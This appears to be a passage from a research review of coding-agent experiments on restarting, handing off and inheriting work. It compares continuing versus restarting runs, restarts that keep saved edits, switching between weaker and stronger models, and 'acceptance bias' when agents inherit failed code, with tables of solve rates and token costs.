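The paper averages over all possible replacements instead of drawing one. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, the replacement has 55,000 left, so a successful replacement counts as a success if it used 50,000 tokens but as a failure if it used 60,000.

The learned policy restarted the half of the unfinished runs with the lowest predicted chance of success. The random policy restarted the same number, chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of runs that solved their task within 75,000 tokens.

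| Agent software and model | Continue | Learned restart | Random restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder (main setting) | 46.15 | 41.53 | 41.99 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.71 | 20.66 | 18.68 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.19 | 20.16 | 19.39 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.05 | 35.76 | 36.42 |

Continuing did better in all four settings and used fewer tokens on average. The full comparison covers 224 configurations, which vary in token cap (four values), stopping threshold (seven) and restart policy (two). In 216, continuing was better on success rate or token use and at least as good on the other. Seven were ties, all at the lowest cap of 30,000 tokens. In the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run.

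The learned policy beat the random one in two settings, although it couldn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. It did so by mostly restarting hard tasks, where continuing rarely succeeds and restarting therefore loses little. Choosing among attempts at the same task changed the result by at most a quarter of a point.

Once the prediction fails, restarting is almost bound to lower the success rate. Let F(x) be the chance that a fresh run solves a given task within x tokens. If the unfinished run is no worse than a typical one, continuing it succeeds with a probability of about F(75,000), and replacing it succeeds with probability F(55,000). F never falls as x grows, so restarting can't improve the chance of success. In the main setting, restarting half the runs at random lowered the success rate by 4.2 points, or about 8 points per restarted run. Restarting would therefore help only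 if a warning picked out attempts whose chances were more than 8 points below normal for their task.

The replay has limits. The recorded agents weren't told about the caps, and an agent told that it had 55,000 tokens left might finish sooner. The predictors were simple, and the four settings used open-weight models. The replay also tested restarts at only one point in the run.

The loss from restarting also depends on how the budget counts tokens. The study counts each message once, but an agent normally rereads its whole conversation at every step, so the tokens it processes grow roughly with the square of the run's length. If the cap applied to processed tokens at full price, the replacement could run to about 72,000 tokens, since 20² + 72² is close to 75². Restarting would then lose much less, but it still wouldn't gain anything, because the replacement would be no better than the run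 it replaced. Providers discount text they have already processed, so real prices fall somewhere between these two ways of counting.

None of this applies directly to a run that has finished and failed a test. Such a run no longer has a head start, so the argument from F doesn't hold.

### Restarting with the saved edits

A restart can also keep part of the work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used a small monitor that reads the bug report and the agent's recent steps. When the monitor predicts failure, the same model starts again with an empty conversation, and the software offers it the edits from the stopped run as a patch. The patch is not applied at first, and the prompt describes it as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. The agent can read, apply, remove or ignore it.

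The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with the monitor set to stop no more than about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

| Model | No restarts (% solved) | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits | Extra tokens, cold | Extra tokens, saved edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 52.0 | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6 | 66.8 | 71.8 | 18% | 44% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 10% | 37% |

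The published rates imply that the monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 Qwen3.6-27B runs, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Cold restarts rescued 4.6 of the 23 and lost 4.4 of the 16, so they gained almost nothing. Restarts with saved edits rescued 6.6 and lost only 1.4. Three of the five percentage points between the two methods therefore come from losing fewer runs that would have succeeded without a restart.

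The cold-restart figure is consistent with *Continue or Restart?*, where a replacement attempt had only the remainder of the cap and did worse than continuing. Here the replacement had a full new budget and had roughly no net effect, which is expected if the monitor mostly detects hard tasks. The smaller gains of 1.6 and 1.4 points for the other two models may be noise or a weak signal about individual attempts.

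Restarts with saved edits used 44% more tokens than single runs, and cold restarts used 18% more, so the comparison isn't at equal budget. One reason for the extra tokens is that the software lets a run continue after the alarm until it has gone five steps without an edit. When the software instead saved the edits as soon as the alarm went off, restarts lost 18.8% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, up from 8.8%, probably because some patches were half finished. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether using the same tokens for extra independent runs, then choosing among the results, would work better. The test set has 100 tasks with five runs each, so the 5-point difference is 25 runs out of 500.

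They also tried letting the run continue with advice from Claude Sonnet 4 added to the prompt. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 4.2 points but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's score by 3.2 points.

### Taking over from a weaker or stronger model

In those restarts, the agent received edits made by the same model. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through a run on SWE-bench Verified. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first model's edits always stayed on disk, but the researchers varied how much of its conversation the second model could read.

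The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. It includes only tasks on which the first model was still working at the switch, so the score of a model working alone differs between columns.

| What the second model starts from | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and full conversation | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Edits and the first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
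| Edits only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Nothing (second model alone) | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |

The stronger models did better the less they inherited. Opus's solve rate was 10 points lower when it continued Haiku's conversation than when it started from scratch, and Sol's was 16 points lower in the equivalent comparison. Dropping the conversation but keeping the weaker model's edits recovered part of the loss, more for Sol than for Opus. The remaining loss of 4 to 7 points suggests that the edits do some harm by themselves. This resembles the anchoring seen with single programs, although here the models are strong and the work is unfinished rather than known to be wrong.

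The order reverses for the weaker models. Luna solved 81.0% of the tasks with Sol's edits and conversation, 75.4% with the edits alone and 63.6% from scratch. So inherited work helps or hurts depending on whether the model that produced it was better than the one that takes over.

A cold restart can even be cheaper. Continuing Haiku's conversation with Opus cost $1.61 per task, while starting Opus afresh cost $0.90, including Haiku's abandoned run. Opus had to process Haiku's long conversation at every step, which made each step 2.2 times as expensive as when it worked from a summary. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper ($0.36 against $0.51) but solved far fewer tasks.

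Ganz and colleagues combined the cost of the abandoned part with the results of the second model's ordinary runs instead of running the restarts separately. That is reasonable, because a cold restart keeps nothing that could change its outcome. A more important limit is that they switched models at fixed points in the run, whether or not the first model was doing badly. A user who switches only when the cheaper model is doing badly might see different results.

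### Inheriting work that looks finished

An agent may also receive work that someone has already declared complete. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 198 cases in which an agent submitted its work as finished but the work failed the hidden tests. The cases come from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in code repositories, and Terminal-Bench, where the agent works on a whole machine through its command line. Three open-weight models produced the failed work.

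Five other agents then attempted the same tasks, once from a clean start and once from the failed work. In the second condition, they received the original request and the files as the first agent had left them. Nobody told them about the earlier attempt, so unlike the repair experiments, this one measures the effect of inherited code without feedback.

The table shows results on DeepSWE. The fourth column gives the share of failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. The last two columns cover only the tests that the inherited code failed, and show how many the agent passed from each starting point.

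| Agent | Clean start (% solved) | Inherited work (% solved) | Same tests still failing (% of failed runs) | Those tests passed, clean start (%) | Those tests passed, inherited work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 27.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 58.9 | 84.1 | 47.7 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 14.4 |
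| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 39.1 |

The agents lost between 20.6 and 53.5 points, with losses on Terminal-Bench between 20.6 and 34.9. The same agents passed most of the relevant tests when they wrote the code themselves, so lack of ability can't explain the losses.

The inherited work was usually almost right. On DeepSWE, the median case already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Failed programs that were close to correct seemed to help the small models in İşcan's experiments, but those models were told in the prompt that the program had failed. An agent without that information has little reason to look for a fault in a nearly correct solution. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash read the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, saw them pass and submitted the work without changing any files. The submission still failed eleven hidden tests, all of which the model had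 passed from a clean start.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent judges what remains to be done from the existing work rather than from the request. The best evidence comes from files that the reference solution changes but the first agent had left alone. Agents changed such files in 41% to 48% of runs when they started clean, but in only 7% to 15% when they inherited the earlier work, even though they often opened the files. All the agents inspected the earlier changes, and none discarded them to start over.

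In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect in the inherited code and tried to fix it. Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did this in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6-Sol also took about as many steps as it did from a clean start, while the others took fewer. It still lost 32 points, so noticing a defect was often not enough to repair it. A notice that the inherited work had failed might help the other agents more than GPT-6-Sol, but the study did not test this.

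*Recovery-Bench* (2025) is closer to that situation. It replays a weaker agent's failed runs on Terminal-Bench and gives a second agent the task of recovering from them. According to Li and colleagues, its main finding is that more context from the failed attempt can hurt. This agrees with the results for Opus and Sol, which did better without the weaker model's conversation.

### A session that keeps working on the wrong thing

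An agent can also get stuck on its own work while it still has plenty of budget. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild whole programs, each from its documentation and a working copy. The agents could run the copy on any input and compare its output with that of the new program.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone for 20 hours on delta, a program that displays differences between files. Its version passed 706 of 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and 714 at the end. By the sixth hour, the version's output matched the original's on all 34 examples supplied with the task, and the agent then began generating its own random test inputs. In the last six hours, 79% of its cycles of editing and testing went to these generated cases, which had little to do with the remaining failures. A separate run, in which one agent directed several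 others, took 4.3 hours to pass 143 of the 235 tests that the single agent never passed.

That comparison doesn't show that a cold restart would have helped. Running several agents costs several times as much per hour and spreads the work over more features. Three other single-agent runs passed an average of 54% of the tests after four hours, while the stuck run ended at 75%, so a single agent starting over would have had a lot of catching up to do.

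Lyu and colleagues tested whether keeping the code but clearing the conversation every three hours worked better than resuming the old session, using three programs and two models. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, but they finished clearly ahead in only one. In that case, GPT-6.1 Sol had been rebuilding delta for about eight hours. Over the next hour, the resumed session checked its program against the original 55 times. It spent 52 of those checks on syntax highlighting, which mattered to only one of the 173 failing tests, and passed no more tests than before. Two fresh sessions on the same code checked many more features and passed 19 and 48 more tests.

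Clearing the conversation helped GPT-5.6 Sol much less on the same program. Two chains of fresh sessions raised the number of tests its code passed from 709 to 734 and 752 in 12 hours, but both ended well below a multi-agent run of equal cost that had started from scratch. The single agent had put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, and the researchers suspect that this structure limited later sessions. If so, clearing the conversation isn't enough when the inherited code is poorly structured.

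Fresh sessions can find faults that the original session keeps missing. While rebuilding a compiler, one agent added a check that rejected valid programs containing a certain kind of line break. It then retested its work only on one-line programs, which all passed. Four new sessions that took over the code each found the fault within 4 to 38 minutes by writing test programs with several lines. These sessions had the original compiler to compare with and instructions to fix every difference. The agents in *SWE-Residual* had neither, which may be why inherited code misled them much more often.

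### Why the results differ

The studies appear to disagree about whether old work is worth keeping, but they gave the second attempt very different conditions.

| Second attempt | Work kept | Author of that work | What the agent knows | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Continue or Restart?* | None | – | Only the task | Rest of the cap | Worse than continuing |
| Wang, cold restart | None | – | Only the task | Full new budget | Same as continuing, or slightly better |
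| Wang, saved edits | Edits, optional | Same model | Edits come from a stopped run | Full new budget | Better than continuing |
| Ganz, weaker to stronger | Edits, in place | Weaker model | Another agent has worked on the task | Costs recorded, not matched | Worse than a cold restart |
| Li | Edits, in place | Another model | Only the task | Same as a clean start | Much worse than a clean start |
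| Lyu, fresh session | Code and notes | Same model | Must look for differences from the original | Several hours | Faster start than resuming |

(The Ganz row describes the version that kept only the edits.)

Wang's and Li's results differ partly because they selected the work differently. About 41% of the Qwen3.6-27B runs that Wang's monitor stopped would have succeeded, so many of the saved edits were worth keeping. *SWE-Residual* deliberately included only incorrect work. A user who inherits a random piece of submitted work would lose less on average than Li measured, because some of it would be correct.

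Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. Even among runs that would have failed, Wang's agents succeeded more often with the saved edits (29%) than without them (20%). Those agents knew the edits were unverified and had to decide whether to apply them, while Li's agents found the edits already in place and had no reason to doubt them. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which of these differences matters most.

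An experiment on Li's cases could settle part of this. The same agents could start from the same failed work with a one-line notice that it fails, from that work with the output of a failing test, or from clean code with the failed edits available as a patch. The notice would serve as a placebo control for the test output, as in Verma's experiment with small models, and Li's cases already include a clean start for comparison. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest way to use an old patch is the one Wang and colleagues tested, in which the new agent starts from clean code and has to choose to apply the patch.
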